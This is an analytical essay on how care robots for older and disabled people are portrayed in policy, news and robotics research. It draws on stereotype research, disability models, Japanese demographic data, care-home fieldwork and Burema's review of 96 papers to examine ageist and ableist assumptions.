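# How care robots for older and disabled people are portrayed, and the stereotypes those portrayals carry

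## Care robots and the idea of a stereotype

*A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in May, describes Brenda and Brian Marquis of Durham, New Hampshire, and Robbie, a wheeled robot that leads Brian through his exercises and reminds him to eat and drink. The headline ends with a question about robots "for an aging population", although the Marquises are both 59 and both disabled.

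A care robot here means any robot meant to help with the care, company or daily life of older or disabled people. Governments, engineers, advertisers, journalists and novelists have all described such robots, and they tend to portray the people who would use them as frail, lonely, dependent or in need of repair. That portrayal may be accurate for a particular person, or it may be a stereotype, a fixed idea about a whole group that a writer or designer applies to its members. Telling the two apart takes some vocabulary from robotics, psychology and disability studies.

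### Kinds of care robot, and how common they are

A social robot helps by talking, reacting or keeping company. The best-known example is Paro, a Japanese machine in the shape of a baby seal that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it. A physically assistive robot moves objects or bodies. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2024) reviews 87 papers on robots that help people to eat, dress, wash or move around. A typical one is a robotic arm that feeds someone who cannot move their own arms. A remotely operated robot is steered by a person somewhere else. The Giraff, a screen on a wheeled base, lets a relative or nurse drive it around an older person's home and hold a video call there.

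According to Nanavati and colleagues, research on physically assistive robots is mostly about people with motor impairments, people who are blind or have low vision, and older people, while research on social robots concentrates on autistic people, people with dementia and older people. The two categories can overlap in practice. Robbie is a Stretch 4, from a line of robots whose earlier models have an arm for picking things up, but it mostly gives Brian Marquis prompts, such as a question from a screen with googly eyes followed by an exercise video.

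Very few people live with a care robot. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, registered 536 sales of robots for care at home in 2024, out of about 20.1 million consumer robots, or roughly one in 37,500 (*Executive Summary World Robotics 2025*, 2025). The federation counts only what a sample of suppliers report, so the real number is probably higher, but it would have to be far higher for care robots to be common. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives no separate figure for home care in 2025. It does give one for full-size humanoids, the robots that illustrators favour. About 7,000 were sold worldwide, for commercial and professional work, and many current uses still need a human operator.

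Institutions use more care robots. *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026), a study of technology and working conditions in care by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, surveyed providers across the country in autumn 2025 and received 6,875 replies, a response rate of 35%. Among residential and overnight facilities, 47.2% had monitoring equipment, up from 30.0% three years earlier. This equipment consists largely of networked sensors, which few people would recognise as robots. Smaller shares had bathing aids (26.2%), devices that help staff lift or transfer a resident (15.8%), mobility aids (4.4%) and communication devices (2.9%), the group closest to social robots. Among services that visit people at home, 0.7% had communication devices. *介護ロボット・ＩＣＴの導入状況に関するアンケート調査結果*, a survey by Fukuoka Prefecture in southern Japan from the same autumn, found that 18.6% of the 1,386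 providers who replied used care robots, another 8.9% used them in part, and 58.2% had none. Only one provider in six replied, so these shares are rough and could be too high or too low.

Most people's idea of a care robot, and of the person who uses one, therefore comes from portrayals and not from acquaintance.

### Ageism and ableism

Ageism is prejudice, stereotyping or discrimination based on age. Hostile ageism is easy to spot, as in complaints that older people cost too much, hold up the queue or cannot learn. Benevolent ageism is warm or protective treatment that assumes older people are less capable. A doctor who explains a man's prescription to his daughter while he sits beside her is practising it, even if the doctor is fond of him. *A Social Psychological Perspective on the Stigmatization of Older Adults*, a chapter from the US National Academies, gives the example of the "perfect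 grandmother", whom people like for her warmth but assume to be mentally less able.

Ableism is bias against disabled people and in favour of non-disabled ways of living. It includes open contempt, as well as the assumptions that walking badly is better than using a wheelchair well and that a disabled person's main wish must be to stop being disabled. The writer Ashley Shew uses the word "technoableism" for the form of ableism that treats disability as a problem technology should fix.

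The two biases overlap, since much of what people fear about old age is disability, but they are separate. The disabled people in a rehabilitation study may mostly be in their thirties, and many people of 80 need no help with anything. The headline about the Marquises conflates the two biases by using a couple in late middle age, one of whom has a brain injury from a car crash, to raise a question about ageing.

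### Warm but not competent

Psychologists usually explain why affection and low expectations occur together with the stereotype content model. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) set it out in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, arguing against an older view of prejudice as plain dislike. They reasoned that people want to know what a stranger intends and whether the stranger can carry it out. Judgments of intent form the dimension of warmth (friendly, sincere, good-natured), and judgments of ability form the dimension of competence (capable, skilful, intelligent). High and low levels of each make four combinations, each associated with its own emotion.

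| Stereotype | Emotion | Examples from the American research |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Admiration | The middle class, one's own group |
| Warm, not competent | Pity | Older people, disabled people, housewives |
| Competent, not warm | Envy | Rich people, Asian Americans |
| Neither | Contempt | Welfare recipients |

The model also predicts how people will rate a group from its place in society. People infer competence from status, assuming that those in good positions earned them by ability. They infer warmth from a lack of competition, because a group that does not seem to be after anyone's job or resources looks harmless and therefore nice. Older and disabled people are commonly seen as having low status and little power to compete, so both groups are rated low in competence and high in warmth. Fiske and colleagues think this pairing is also convenient, because low competence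 justifies the group's lower position and the compliment about warmth makes that position easier to accept.

In the original surveys, American respondents rated 24 social groups on five-point scales for traits of warmth and competence, as well as for status and competitiveness. The surveys were designed to measure shared cultural stereotypes, which people can know without holding. *This Old Stereotype* (Cuddy, Norton and Fiske, 2005) reports that "elderly people" scored 2.63 for competence, against an average of 3.10 for all groups, and 3.78 for warmth, against 3.18. Few groups scored lower on competence, and almost none scored higher on warmth. Disabled people were in the same cluster. The paper also cites earlier studies showing that people judge disabled people incompetent even in matters unrelated to their disability.

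Respondents were rating only a label, and half a point on a five-point scale is not a large gap. Their answers also don't show how they treat an actual neighbour. But students in Belgium, Costa Rica, Hong Kong, Israel, Japan and South Korea also rated older people as warmer than they were competent, with average scores of 3.49 for warmth and 2.53 for competence. The three East Asian samples had nearly the same scores, which counts against the idea that Confucian respect for elders protects them from this stereotype.

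Cuddy and colleagues also tested whether an older person can escape the stereotype. They gave 55 Princeton students a short description of George, a 71-year-old retired plumber who plays golf and sees his grandchildren. Some students also read that George had memory problems and that his wife had to tell him where he had left his keys. Others read that he was proud of his perfect memory and found the keys himself. *Corrigendum to: This Old Stereotype* (Cuddy, Norton and Fiske, 2016), which corrected the original results, gives the forgetful George a warmth score of 7.47 out of 9, compared with 6.85 for the George with a good memory and 6.59 for the George with no further description. With fewer than 20 students per version, this is weak evidence. If the result holds, it may help explain why a helpless user is such an appealing figure in a story about a robot.

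The pairing leads to pity because people tend to feel it towards someone below them who is not to blame for their misfortune. In research on illness that Cuddy and colleagues cite, AIDS from a blood transfusion drew more pity than AIDS from drug use. People are not blamed for old age or most impairments. In the survey data, college students reported more pity for older people than for 79% of the other groups, together with some admiration and almost no contempt.

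Pity can easily lead to paternalism, which means deciding things for people, for their own good, without asking them. Someone who is dear but not capable seems to need looking after but not consulting. Pity can also lead people to do nothing, and *Doddery but dear* (2020), a review for the English charity the Centre for Ageing Better, links it to passive harm such as neglect and exclusion. Stereotype embodiment theory describes how older people may also come to believe what others assume about them. A care robot can fit into any of these patterns without anyone involved feeling hostile, so searching the literature on care robots for insults would miss most of what matters.

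### Where the problem lies

Writers on disability distinguish two models of it. In the medical model, the problem lies in a person's body or mind, and the right response is to cure, treat or compensate for it. In the social model, which the British sociologist Mike Oliver named in 1983, people have impairments but their surroundings disable them. When a wheelchair user cannot get up a staircase, the problem is their legs under the medical model and the lack of a ramp under the social model. Critics of the social model reply that pain and fatigue remain even when a building has a ramp, and many disabled people draw on both models.

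Robots can fit either model of disability. Nanavati and colleagues use the social model, describing disability as a mismatch between a person's abilities and their environment, and they present robots as a way to make the physical world more accessible. A feeding arm, for example, lets someone eat when they choose rather than when an aide is free. But a robot that carries a person up the stairs leaves the stairs in place, so the social model does not settle whether a given robot is a good idea.

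Brenda Marquis's explanation of why she wanted a robot is much closer to the social model than the word "ailing" is. She told the Associated Press that the couple were "trapped in a problem here in New Hampshire" of finding and recruiting enough home care. She uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after her husband, and started the project by emailing a robotics professor to ask about robotic dogs.

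For old age, the comparable distinction comes from the British historian Peter Laslett, who divided life into four ages by how people live rather than by their age in years. The four are childhood dependence, working adulthood, a third age of personal fulfilment, and a fourth age of final dependence and decline. The scheme gave older people a public role other than being ill. It also left two stereotypes, the golfer and the patient, and the cheerful one can do harm too, because it can make decline look like a failure of effort. Portrayals of robots can mix the two. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, describes third-age behaviour in a fourth-age setting, with residents of a Shenzhen nursing home teasing one robot for sleeping in, playing Chinese chess against another and following yet another through tai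 chi.

Engineers need some picture of the people they are designing for. Sociologists of technology call this a user representation, whether it comes from interviews, statistics, the designers' own relatives or guesswork. In 1990 Steve Woolgar described how designers "configure" users by making some uses easy and others difficult, and in 1992 Madeleine Akrich wrote about how designers inscribe their view of the world into an object. On this account, a reminder robot with no button for "stop reminding me" embodies a view of its user, even if nobody on the team ever stated it.

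It also matters who counts as the user. When Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare asked facilities what had prompted them to buy care technology, the listed answers were proposals from directors, managers or care staff, a subsidy, a sales approach, and a recommendation from another facility. The list did not include a resident's request. Momotaz Begum, the computer scientist whose laboratory runs Robbie, did ask older people in memory care units what they would like, and many preferred something like a pet. They compared Stretch to a coat hanger. Begum responds that a robot has to move about and do useful work to relieve caregivers, and that over time its look turned out not to matter. She may well be right, but her argument gives caregivers' needs more weight than older people's stated preferences.

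### True statements and stereotypes

Mentioning frailty is not necessarily ageist. "Some people over 85 need daily help" is true and limited in scope, and anyone can check it by counting. A designer cannot infer from it that the 86-year-old woman about to try the robot needs help. But "Older people are frail" contains no "some" or "most", so no number of vigorous 80-year-olds refutes it. People readily accept such sentences on slim evidence (ticks carry Lyme disease, although most ticks do not) and then expect the trait in the next group member they meet.

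A stereotype also extends to traits that nobody has examined. A person who needs help with bathing may be able to manage money, judge character or program a computer, but the finding that people doubt disabled people's competence in unrelated matters suggests that observers easily forget this. A paper about a robot for people with advanced dementia may accurately say that its users need prompting, but the same statement about older people in general would be false.

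Stereotypes are hardest to judge when every sentence in a portrayal is accurate. Brian Marquis has dementia, and it is not demeaning to report that a robot reminds him to drink water. But if nearly every story about a care robot features someone in his position, readers will come to think that older and disabled people are generally like this, even though no individual story is at fault. For that reason, much of the research on these portrayals compares large numbers of papers, pictures or news stories instead of faulting individual ones.

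## The policy argument: an ageing population as a problem for robots to solve

Officials and engineers usually justify care robots with an argument about population. Neven and Peine (2017), in *From Triple Win to Triple Sin*, an essay on technology and ageing, quote a typical version from a widely cited article in a robotics journal. It runs roughly like this:

1. The share of the world's people who are over 60 will double between 2000 and 2050, so more people will have chronic illnesses.
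2. Nurses and carers are already in short supply.
3. Nursing homes and hospitals are expensive, and most older people want to stay in their own homes.
4. Robots can help close the gap between the care people need and the care they can get.

Each step has some truth to it but adds an assumption about older people that isn't in the population figures. Inferring more illness directly from a larger number of people over 60 treats age as a measure of health. Discussing a carer shortage in these terms presents older people as recipients of care, though many of them provide it. According to *Elderly Caregivers Increasingly Common in Japanese Households*, a Nippon.com article, both the carer and the person cared for were 75 or older in 37.1% of Japanese households that looked after a family member in 2025.

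Arguments about cost portray older people as an expense, usually one that is growing out of control. Adnkronos' *Japan FY '24 Social Security Benefits Up 2 Pct* (2026) reports that Japan's social security benefits rose by 2% in fiscal 2024 but fell from 21.9% to 21.53% of GDP, because the economy grew faster. Robots solve the problem only if care consists of separate tasks that a machine can take over and older people are willing to have a machine do them.

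### Who counts as dependent

The argument usually rests on the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 and over for every 100 people aged 15 to 64. The Cabinet Office's yearly white paper on ageing (2026) reports that in October 2025 Japan had 36.22 million people aged 65 and over and 73.53 million aged 15 to 64, a ratio of 49. It also gives the inverse, 2.0 people of working age for each older person, compared with 12.1 in 1950. The English edition, the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on the Ageing Society* (2025), labels that line on its chart as the population "to support those aged 65 and over".

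Many of those 36 million people support themselves. About 9.3 million people over 65 had jobs, making up one in seven of the country's workers, according to The Star's *Japan's share of population aged 65 or older hits record high* (2025). The ratio still counts these workers as people who need support, while counting every 15-year-old school pupil as someone who provides it.

Japan also has a direct measure of who needs help. Under its long-term care insurance, local governments assess applicants and certify those who need either light support or fuller care. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare counted 20.2% of insured people over 65 as certified at the end of May 2026. The rate rises with age, from 4.4% among people aged 65 to 74 to 17.5% among those aged 75 to 84 and 59.1% among those aged 85 and over, according to Cabinet Office figures for fiscal 2023.

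The table compares three ways of counting. The 2070 column uses the official population projection and assumes that each age group will still need help at the 2023 rate.

| People per 100 aged 15 to 64 in Japan | 2025 | 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 65 and over | 49 | 74 |
| Everyone aged 75 and over | 29 | 48 |
| People over 65 certified as needing support or care | 10 | 20 |

The usual ratio therefore overstates present need about fivefold. Even the bottom row is too high, since it includes people who need only light support. But the bottom row doubles by 2070, while the top row rises by half. The problem remains after this correction, but it concerns people over 85, whose numbers should rise from about 7 million to 11 million, rather than older people in general.

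The same projection has the number of Japanese over 65 falling to about 34 million in 2070. The ratio gets worse because low birth rates shrink the working-age population from 74 million to 45 million, though the problem is described as ageing.

In its 2025 report, Japan's Cabinet Office calls it "impractical to take a uniform approach to those aged 65 and over" and mentions a proposal by two learned societies to start old age at 75. The 2026 edition has a feature on towns where residents can be on the "supporting" side as well as the "supported" one, but it still includes the chart that divides the two sides at 65.

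### The shortage of carers

Japan does have a shortage of care workers. The Cabinet Office reports that in 2025 there were 4.03 vacancies for every applicant for care jobs, compared with 1.12 across all occupations. The country had 2.126 million care workers in fiscal 2024, slightly fewer than two years earlier. That is 5.9 for every 100 people over 65, counting each part-timer as one worker. For every 100 people certified as needing care or support, the number of care workers fell from 31.6 in fiscal 2019 to 29.5 in 2024. In the year 2021–22, about 106,000 people left their jobs to look after a relative, and three-quarters of them were women.

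Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, cite estimates that Japan will be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. ILC-Japan (2026), a research centre on longevity, summarises an OECD projection that public spending on long-term care in member countries will nearly double by 2050, to 2.8% of GDP, mainly because more older people will need care.

Demography doesn't fully explain the shortage of care workers, though. Eggleston and colleagues report that Japanese care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. The government sets the prices that care homes may charge, so a home that can't find staff can't raise its fees to offer higher pay. Raising pay would cost public money and draw workers from other short-handed industries, but it is an option, and arguments that go directly from birth rates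 to robots leave it out.

### National programmes

In March 2009 a Japanese government panel expected that robots would be providing day care and nursing in the country's households within five years, according to The Japan Times (2009). In 2013 two ministries picked tasks, such as lifting people, and began to subsidise robots for those tasks.

*New Robot Strategy* (Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization, 2015) makes this argument most fully. It calls Japan an "advanced country of challenging issues", meaning that Japan has met the problems of ageing before other countries and can sell them the solutions. Some of it is quite sober, such as its forecast that Japan would need about 2.5 million care workers by 2025. The actual workforce in fiscal 2024 was about 370,000 smaller. The strategy also rejects the humanoid nurse, on the ground that care homes could never afford one, in favour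 of cheap devices for moving, toileting, bathing and monitoring people.

For 2020, the strategy set a target of a 50 billion yen market for nursing care robots, according to the official summary from the Cabinet Secretariat (2015). (The full English text gives this figure for surgical robots, but a footnote there bases it on demand for nursing, so the summary is probably right.) The strategy also aimed to raise the share of people who would want robots used in their own care from 65.1% to 80%. It treats the reluctance of the remaining third as a number to bring down, partly through "enlightenment activities", rather than as a reason to ask what they disliked. The health ministry had surveyed 220 care home managers and care workers to find out which tasks needed robots.

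The market was slow to develop. The International Federation of Robotics put worldwide sales of robots for nursing care and disability aid at $19.2 million in 2016, according to China Daily's *Robots play a role in elder care* (2018), while Japan's industry ministry forecast $3.8 billion for Japan alone by 2035. The Japanese government had by then spent over $300 million on research and development, according to Ross Clennett (2024), who writes about recruitment. The latest Cabinet Office white paper uses the more modest term "care technology" and describes a new office that helps start-ups bring it to market.

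Other governments have adapted the argument. Hong Kong set up a HK$1 billion fund in 2018 to help services for older and disabled people buy or rent equipment. In 2025, China's ministries of industry and civil affairs began a pilot scheme in which developers test eldercare robots in homes and institutions. Chinese commentary puts more weight on the market than on the crisis. *Les robots d'aide aux personnes âgées doivent considérer l'humain avant tout* (2026), an opinion piece published by People's Daily Online in August, calls China's ageing population a vast "silver economy". It also complains that few engineers understand ageing, and tells companies to ask whether a robot is really the best answer. Yet it asks them to imagine an older person who hesitates before getting up from a chair and is embarrassed to need help.

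### The triple win

European funding is on a similar scale. SPARC, a robotics programme launched in 2014 that covers industry and farming as well as health and home use, was to receive €700 million from the European Commission and €2.1 billion from companies and research bodies. Neven and Peine took part in several European and national programmes on ageing, and their essay is about how people in that field talk.

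According to the "triple win" argument, robots and similar devices save society money on care, give older people better care and let them stay at home, and give industry something to sell and export. The European Innovation Partnership on Active and Healthy Ageing, begun in 2011, promised "a Triple Win for Europe" in almost exactly these terms.

The promise of care robots is persuasive because policy papers first present ageing as a threat. Neven and Peine borrow the Dutch philosopher Rein de Wilde's distinction between futures that beckon and futures that hurtle towards us like a train. Longer lives could easily be a future that beckons, since they mean more years with the people we love, but policy papers always treat them as the train. Neven and Peine think this is because a threat justifies spending now, and because population forecasts are reliable enough to make the threat look certain.

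For the alarm to work, older people have to be ill, forgetful and weak. A growing number of healthy 70-year-olds would simply be a growing number of customers, and no government needs to rescue anyone from customers. So, Neven and Peine argue, the triple win depends on the fourth age, Laslett's stage of dependence and decline, although most retired people are in the third. They see three kinds of harm:

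- The argument justifies any technology for older people, so it gives funders no means of telling a useful one from a useless one.
- The picture that wins the funding puts off the buyers. Many older people, including some whom doctors would call frail, see a product for the frail and conclude that it is for somebody else.
- Objecting looks heartless. Beside the demographic threat stands a "dear old lady", and engineers talk of what they would want for their own mothers and grandmothers.

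The old lady in these portrayals fits a stereotype described by the stereotype content model, in which people are seen as warm but incompetent. Pity for her makes asking what she wants seem less urgent.

The essay draws on Neven and Peine's experience and a few quoted documents, and they say they did not gather data systematically for it. It is better evidence of how the argument works than of how often people make it or how many robots failed because of it. In the officials' defence, most Japanese people over 85 do need some help, and a programme designed around cheerful third-agers could easily leave them out. Neven and Peine's case is strongest against documents that use the needs of the over-85s to describe everyone over 65.

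### Disability as a matter of rights

Policy on care robots for disabled people has a different basis, the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Article 26 obliges governments to "promote the availability, knowledge and use of assistive devices and technologies", which gives disabled people a claim on the state regardless of how much their care costs. *Hopes and fears regarding care robots*, a study of newspapers in Asia and Europe, notes that care robots now count as one kind of assistive technology. It also mentions robots that disabled people use for telework, so the user can be an employee as well as someone in need of care.

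The language of rights is also slanted, since Article 26 is about rehabilitation, which fits the medical model of disability more easily than the social one. Rights also don't bring in money by themselves. Japan's *New Robot Strategy* gives several pages to robots for older people's care but only a few lines to equipment for disabled people's independence, which it says needs support because the market is too small to sustain a business. The two groups could often use the same wheelchair or feeding arm, but forecast sales are higher for older people.

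### What happened in the care homes

The Japanese strategy promised to lighten the work of care staff. To test that promise, the anthropologist James Wright spent three months with the engineers who ran Japan's national care robot project, then seven months observing a care home as it tried out three machines: a lifting robot called Hug, the robot seal Paro, and Pepper, a small humanoid. He described the results to a fellow anthropologist, Jason Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*.

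Staff rejected Hug, a lifting robot, perhaps more firmly than the other two, even though more than 80% of them reported back pain. This was partly because they wanted to care with their own hands. One said that it moved residents "like a piece of luggage". All three robots also created extra work. Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes Wright's list of tasks: staff had to move the robots, clean them, start them up, repeatedly explain them to residents, watch them in use and put them away. Time with the robots replaced time spent talking with residents, which was the skilled part of the job. The home eventually stopped using the robots. In *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, a review of Wright's book, Hundt (2024) concludes from this that "robots demand care too".

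The staff were willing to use machines. They kept records on iPads, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners because nobody wanted to clean the floors. Wright blames the lack of contact between engineers and users, and a view of care he calls "algorithmic", in which looking after someone is a sequence of steps such as moving a body, feeding it and washing it. The last step of the policy argument assumes the same view, which reduces residents to bodies and staff to people who carry out the steps.

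Wright studied one home and three machines that are now old. The main evidence on the other side comes from Eggleston and colleagues, who used a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes, 26% of which had some kind of robot. Well-managed homes may be more likely to buy robots, which could make a simple comparison misleading, so Eggleston and colleagues used differences in subsidies between prefectures. Some prefectures planned to subsidise many more robots per home than others, for reasons that seem to have little to do with staffing, and homes there were more likely to have a robot. Using these differences, the study found that robots made it easier to keep staff and led homes to employ more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts.

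That counts against the fear that robots push carers out, and it suggests that they made the job more bearable. But the survey had no data on hours worked, so it can't show whether anyone's workload fell. The raw figures show no real difference in the share of homes that reported trouble keeping staff (31% with robots and 33% without), so the finding depends on the subsidy method. Homes with robots also took on more people, which doesn't fit well with the strategy's hope of "lowering the number of health workers needed".

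In *Robots vs migrants?*, Wright (2019) had already challenged the idea that Japan must choose between robots and foreign carers, and the survey supports that challenge. Among homes with robots, 21% employed foreign workers, compared with 14% of homes without them.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly cover different machines. In the 2017 survey, 14.9% of homes had monitoring robots, which alert staff when someone has got out of bed or fallen, and only 2.8% had communication robots like Paro and Pepper. In the health ministry's autumn 2025 survey, almost half of residential facilities had monitoring equipment, while communication devices were still rare.

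## How robotics research describes older people

Research papers on care robots often open with the population argument that officials use, then describe older people in a sentence or two. Most readers are interested in the robot and skip these sentences. For a 2022 analysis, Dafna Burema read 96 academic publications on social robots for older people to collect such descriptions.

Some roboticists had raised the matter earlier. Weiss, Beer and colleagues (2014), in *Socially assistive robots for the aging population*, invited colleagues to a workshop on whether their field was "trapped in stereotypes". They wanted to compare what projects in the United States, Europe and Asia had found about older people's needs, and they asked whether older people in general oppose technology. They also counted themselves among future users, mentioning the robots "we develop for ourselves when we belong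 to the older population". One of the four organisers was Takanori Shibata, the inventor of Paro, and Burema's examples later included a sentence from a paper he co-wrote.

### How Burema read the papers

In June 2018 Burema searched Scopus, Web of Science and the computer science index DBLP for titles that combined social robots with a word for old age or care, such as "elder", "senior", "dementia" or "Alzheimer". She removed duplicates and papers on other subjects, since "care" also brought up robots for children, as well as papers that did not involve designing or studying a robot, which were mostly reviews. The remaining publications dated from 2003 to 2018 and came from many disciplines, and she did not grade their quality.

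She then looked for statements about older people in general, rather than descriptions of particular people, using Laslett's distinction between an active third age and a dependent fourth age as a guide. She coded each relevant passage, merged codes with the same meaning, and repeated this until a few themes remained. Finally, she worked out how the themes related to one another.

Khosla, Chu and Nguyen wrote in a 2013 paper on a robot called Matilda that "older adults are vulnerable to the experience of loss", and listed losses of health, identity, finances, independence and social connections. Burema picked out "vulnerable" and "loss", which both fit the fourth age. Wada, Shibata and colleagues wrote in 2005 that "elderly people are depressed easily" because they have lost family, friends and social roles. Burema coded this passage the same way because it also moves from loss to weakness,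 and she grouped such passages under the theme of frailty.

Grouping all of these descriptions under frailty loses some information, because only some are stereotypes in the sense of assigning a trait to everyone in the group. Being vulnerable to loss is a risk that could fairly be attributed to anybody, while being easily depressed is a trait. In a 2015 paper on robot therapy, Sung and colleagues wrote only that older people "may" suffer losses and that these "may" lead to depression. Sakamoto and colleagues, by contrast, described ageing in 2016 as "inherently a difficult time".

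Burema identified five recurring representations of older people: as frail by default and independent only through effort, as silent, as technologically illiterate, as a burden on others, and as a problem for society.

The last of these repeats the population argument, merging everyone over some age into what Burema calls a "collective fourth age". The portrayal of older people as a burden is more personal. Fernandes and colleagues introduced a robot that tests older people's cognitive orientation by citing 18.1 billion hours of unpaid care by the families and friends of people with dementia, and promised that robots would reduce the cost of healthcare. Burema found such language mostly, but not only, in papers about dementia or mental illness. A 2018 paper by Boumans and colleagues described questionnaires for older patients as an "undesirable workload" for staff. It also presented older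 people as technologically illiterate, proposing a talking robot to ask the questions on the grounds that they often lack the skills to use a tablet.

### Independent by effort

Many of the 96 publications praise independence, but they can still carry the stereotype. In a 2015 paper on the SocialRobot project, Portugal and colleagues described older people as "active collaborative agents able to make personal choices". Their robot was meant to connect people with their existing friends and relatives, not replace them. But they also presented the robot as an answer to demographic change that would help older people stay independent for as long as possible.

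Burema's point is that this phrase assumes older people will become dependent unless someone intervenes. Writers don't usually describe a 40-year-old as "still" independent. The phrase implies that even an active 70-year-old is someone who hasn't declined yet. The Matilda paper combines this expectation of decline with a robot meant to counter it, since the people it calls vulnerable to loss are to become "productive and useful" with the robot's help.

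This resembles an older dispute in gerontology, the study of ageing. Disengagement theory held that older people naturally withdraw from society. Activity theory and the idea of "successful ageing" replaced it with the view that people can age well by staying busy and making healthy choices. Critics objected that if some people age successfully, others must be failing at it. Martinson and Berridge, in *Successful Aging and Its Discontents* (2015), reviewed 453 articles from 1987 to 2013 that mentioned the idea and found 67 in which criticism of it was a main component. Critics complained, among other things, that the models pay too little attention to what older people themselves think and marginalise anyone who falls short. By the models' standard, a woman with Parkinson's disease has not aged successfully, even if she stayed busy and made healthy choices.

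Two of the critics, Katz and Mikkelsen, add the political objection that if ageing well depends on individual choices, a person who needs care looks partly responsible for needing it, and a government can more easily spend less on providing it. Burema extends this argument to robots. She calls papers about "enabling" older people neoliberal because they shift responsibility from the welfare state to the individual, who is supposed to repair an ageing body with the right device.

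I find the first part of the argument more convincing than the second.

Some of the papers promise savings, but researchers can want cheaper care without telling older people to look after themselves. Japan's government, for example, spent public money on putting robots into care homes.

### Studies of acceptance

Burema's "silent" older people come mainly from studies of acceptance, meaning people's willingness to use a robot and keep using it. In 2008 Heerink and colleagues presented robotic companions as a likely answer to population ageing and labour shortages. They noted that older people "do not always willingly accept new technologies", and set out to learn what designers should do about it. In 2018 Cruz-Sandoval, Favela and Sandoval looked for ways to get people with dementia to accept a social robot. They reasoned that researchers have to understand acceptance before they can find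 out whether the robot does any good, which means persuading people to accept it before there is evidence that it helps them.

The frankest of Burema's examples is a 2014 paper by Stafford and colleagues, who report that women and older people are less accepting of new technology. They observe that researchers can't make older women more accepting "by changing their gender and reducing their age", and so recommend looking for psychological factors that might be easier to modify. Burema checked the work they cited for the first claim, which had found that age and gender are associated with different motives for using technology. That is not the same as lower acceptance.

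A typical acceptance study shows people a robot and asks how useful, pleasant or easy to use it seems. Someone who would rather have a longer visit from a human carer can only express this by giving the robot a low score, which the researchers then treat as a barrier to adoption. Japan's robot strategy also treated reluctance as a barrier.

Older people have some say in robotics research, because acceptance studies ask for their views and they can rate a robot poorly. Their answers also count against the idea that older people can't cope with technology. In *What contribution do robots make to the care of older people?*, Samuel, Correa and colleagues reviewed 60 publications on robots for everyday activities and found that older people mostly thought the robots easy to use and accepted them readily. Most of the studies were small pilots, and people who agree to try a robot are probably keener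 than average. Even so, the pilots should have gone worse if older people were as helpless with machines as some papers' introductions suggest.

### The interventionist logic

Burema explains these habits with an idea from Peine and Neven, whose criticism of the "triple win" covered the policy side of the same problem. Their paper *The co-constitution of ageing and technology* (2020) describes an "interventionist logic" with two halves. Engineers treat ageing as a target, a set of problems that exist before the device does and don't change while they design it. Social scientists treat technology as an instrument, and measure whether older people accept it and how it affects them. Because the work is split this way, hardly anyone studies how the engineers chose the problem.

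The designers of Paro, a robotic pet, meant it to be a companion and to draw out an emotional response, and researchers can test whether it does. They are less likely to ask why loneliness became the problem to solve, or whose loneliness it was. Lazar, Thompson and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking the Design of Robotic Pets for Older Adults*, point out that developers have made robotic pets mainly for an older person "who is perceived as lonely and isolated". The debate about whether such pets deceive people had also left out older people's own views.

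Peine and Neven propose a cycle in which images of ageing influence designers, designers produce devices, and older people adapt the devices, ignore them or build them into their lives. Using the devices then changes what old age is like. Facebook, Skype and WhatsApp have changed it a good deal, although they were hardly made with older people in mind. On this account, a stereotype can persist because designers keep using an image of ageing that no longer matches older people's lives.

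In an earlier article, *From Intervention to Co-constitution* (2019), Peine and Neven partly blame the interventionist logic for the failure of heavily funded technologies for older people to achieve scale and impact. That is plausible, but price and poor performance could also explain much of the failure. The logic is also sometimes right. Someone who can no longer turn a stiff bath tap had that problem before engineers got involved, and a device that turns the tap solves it. Loneliness is harder to solve this way because it may come from bereavement, poor bus services or a dull care home, and a robot seal addresses none of these.

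### Two exceptions, and how much the study can show

Burema found only two publications that described older people differently, both from 2015. Neven and Leeson, who observed older people using robots, argued that robots vary greatly and older people vary even more, so "robots" can't have one clear effect on "older people". Pfadenhauer and Dukat studied Paro in use and declined to say whether it works as therapy. They looked instead at particular encounters and the institutions where these took place.

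Both exceptions avoid the stereotype by not generalising about older people. That is easier for social scientists observing a robot than for engineers, who have to set its volume and screen height. Neven also co-wrote the theory Burema uses to interpret her material, so the exceptions and the criticism come partly from the same person.

Burema counts descriptions of older people as frail as the stereotype, and also descriptions of them as active if they need support for the activity. It is hard to see how an engineer could describe a robot's purpose in a way that would count against her thesis. She also doesn't report how often the portrayals appear. Two publications offered an alternative, but the other 94 may not all have portrayed older people as frail, since some may have said little about them in general. Without a comparison group, it isn't clear how much of this is specific to age.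 Papers on robots for children or surgeons presumably also begin with something their users find difficult, because that is how engineers justify a robot.

Burema coded the material alone, with the concepts of the third and fourth ages already in mind, and chose quotations partly because they were concise and well put. A second reader might have sorted the milder passages differently. She had already read all the papers for another study, which helps make the analysis thorough but doesn't make it more independent.

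Her search required the key words to be in the title, so it probably missed many papers on companion or assistive robots that use other terms. She also left out theoretical papers, which removed much of the writing in which researchers criticise their own field. That rule would have excluded the 2014 workshop, which had a suitable title but no robot of its own. The study is good evidence that such descriptions appeared repeatedly in academic work over fifteen years, but weak evidence of how dominant they were.

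### Since 2018

Burema did not look for change between 2003 and 2018 because she thought ideas about ageing were unlikely to shift much in that time. Later work suggests that the descriptions have lasted, though researchers now criticise them more openly.

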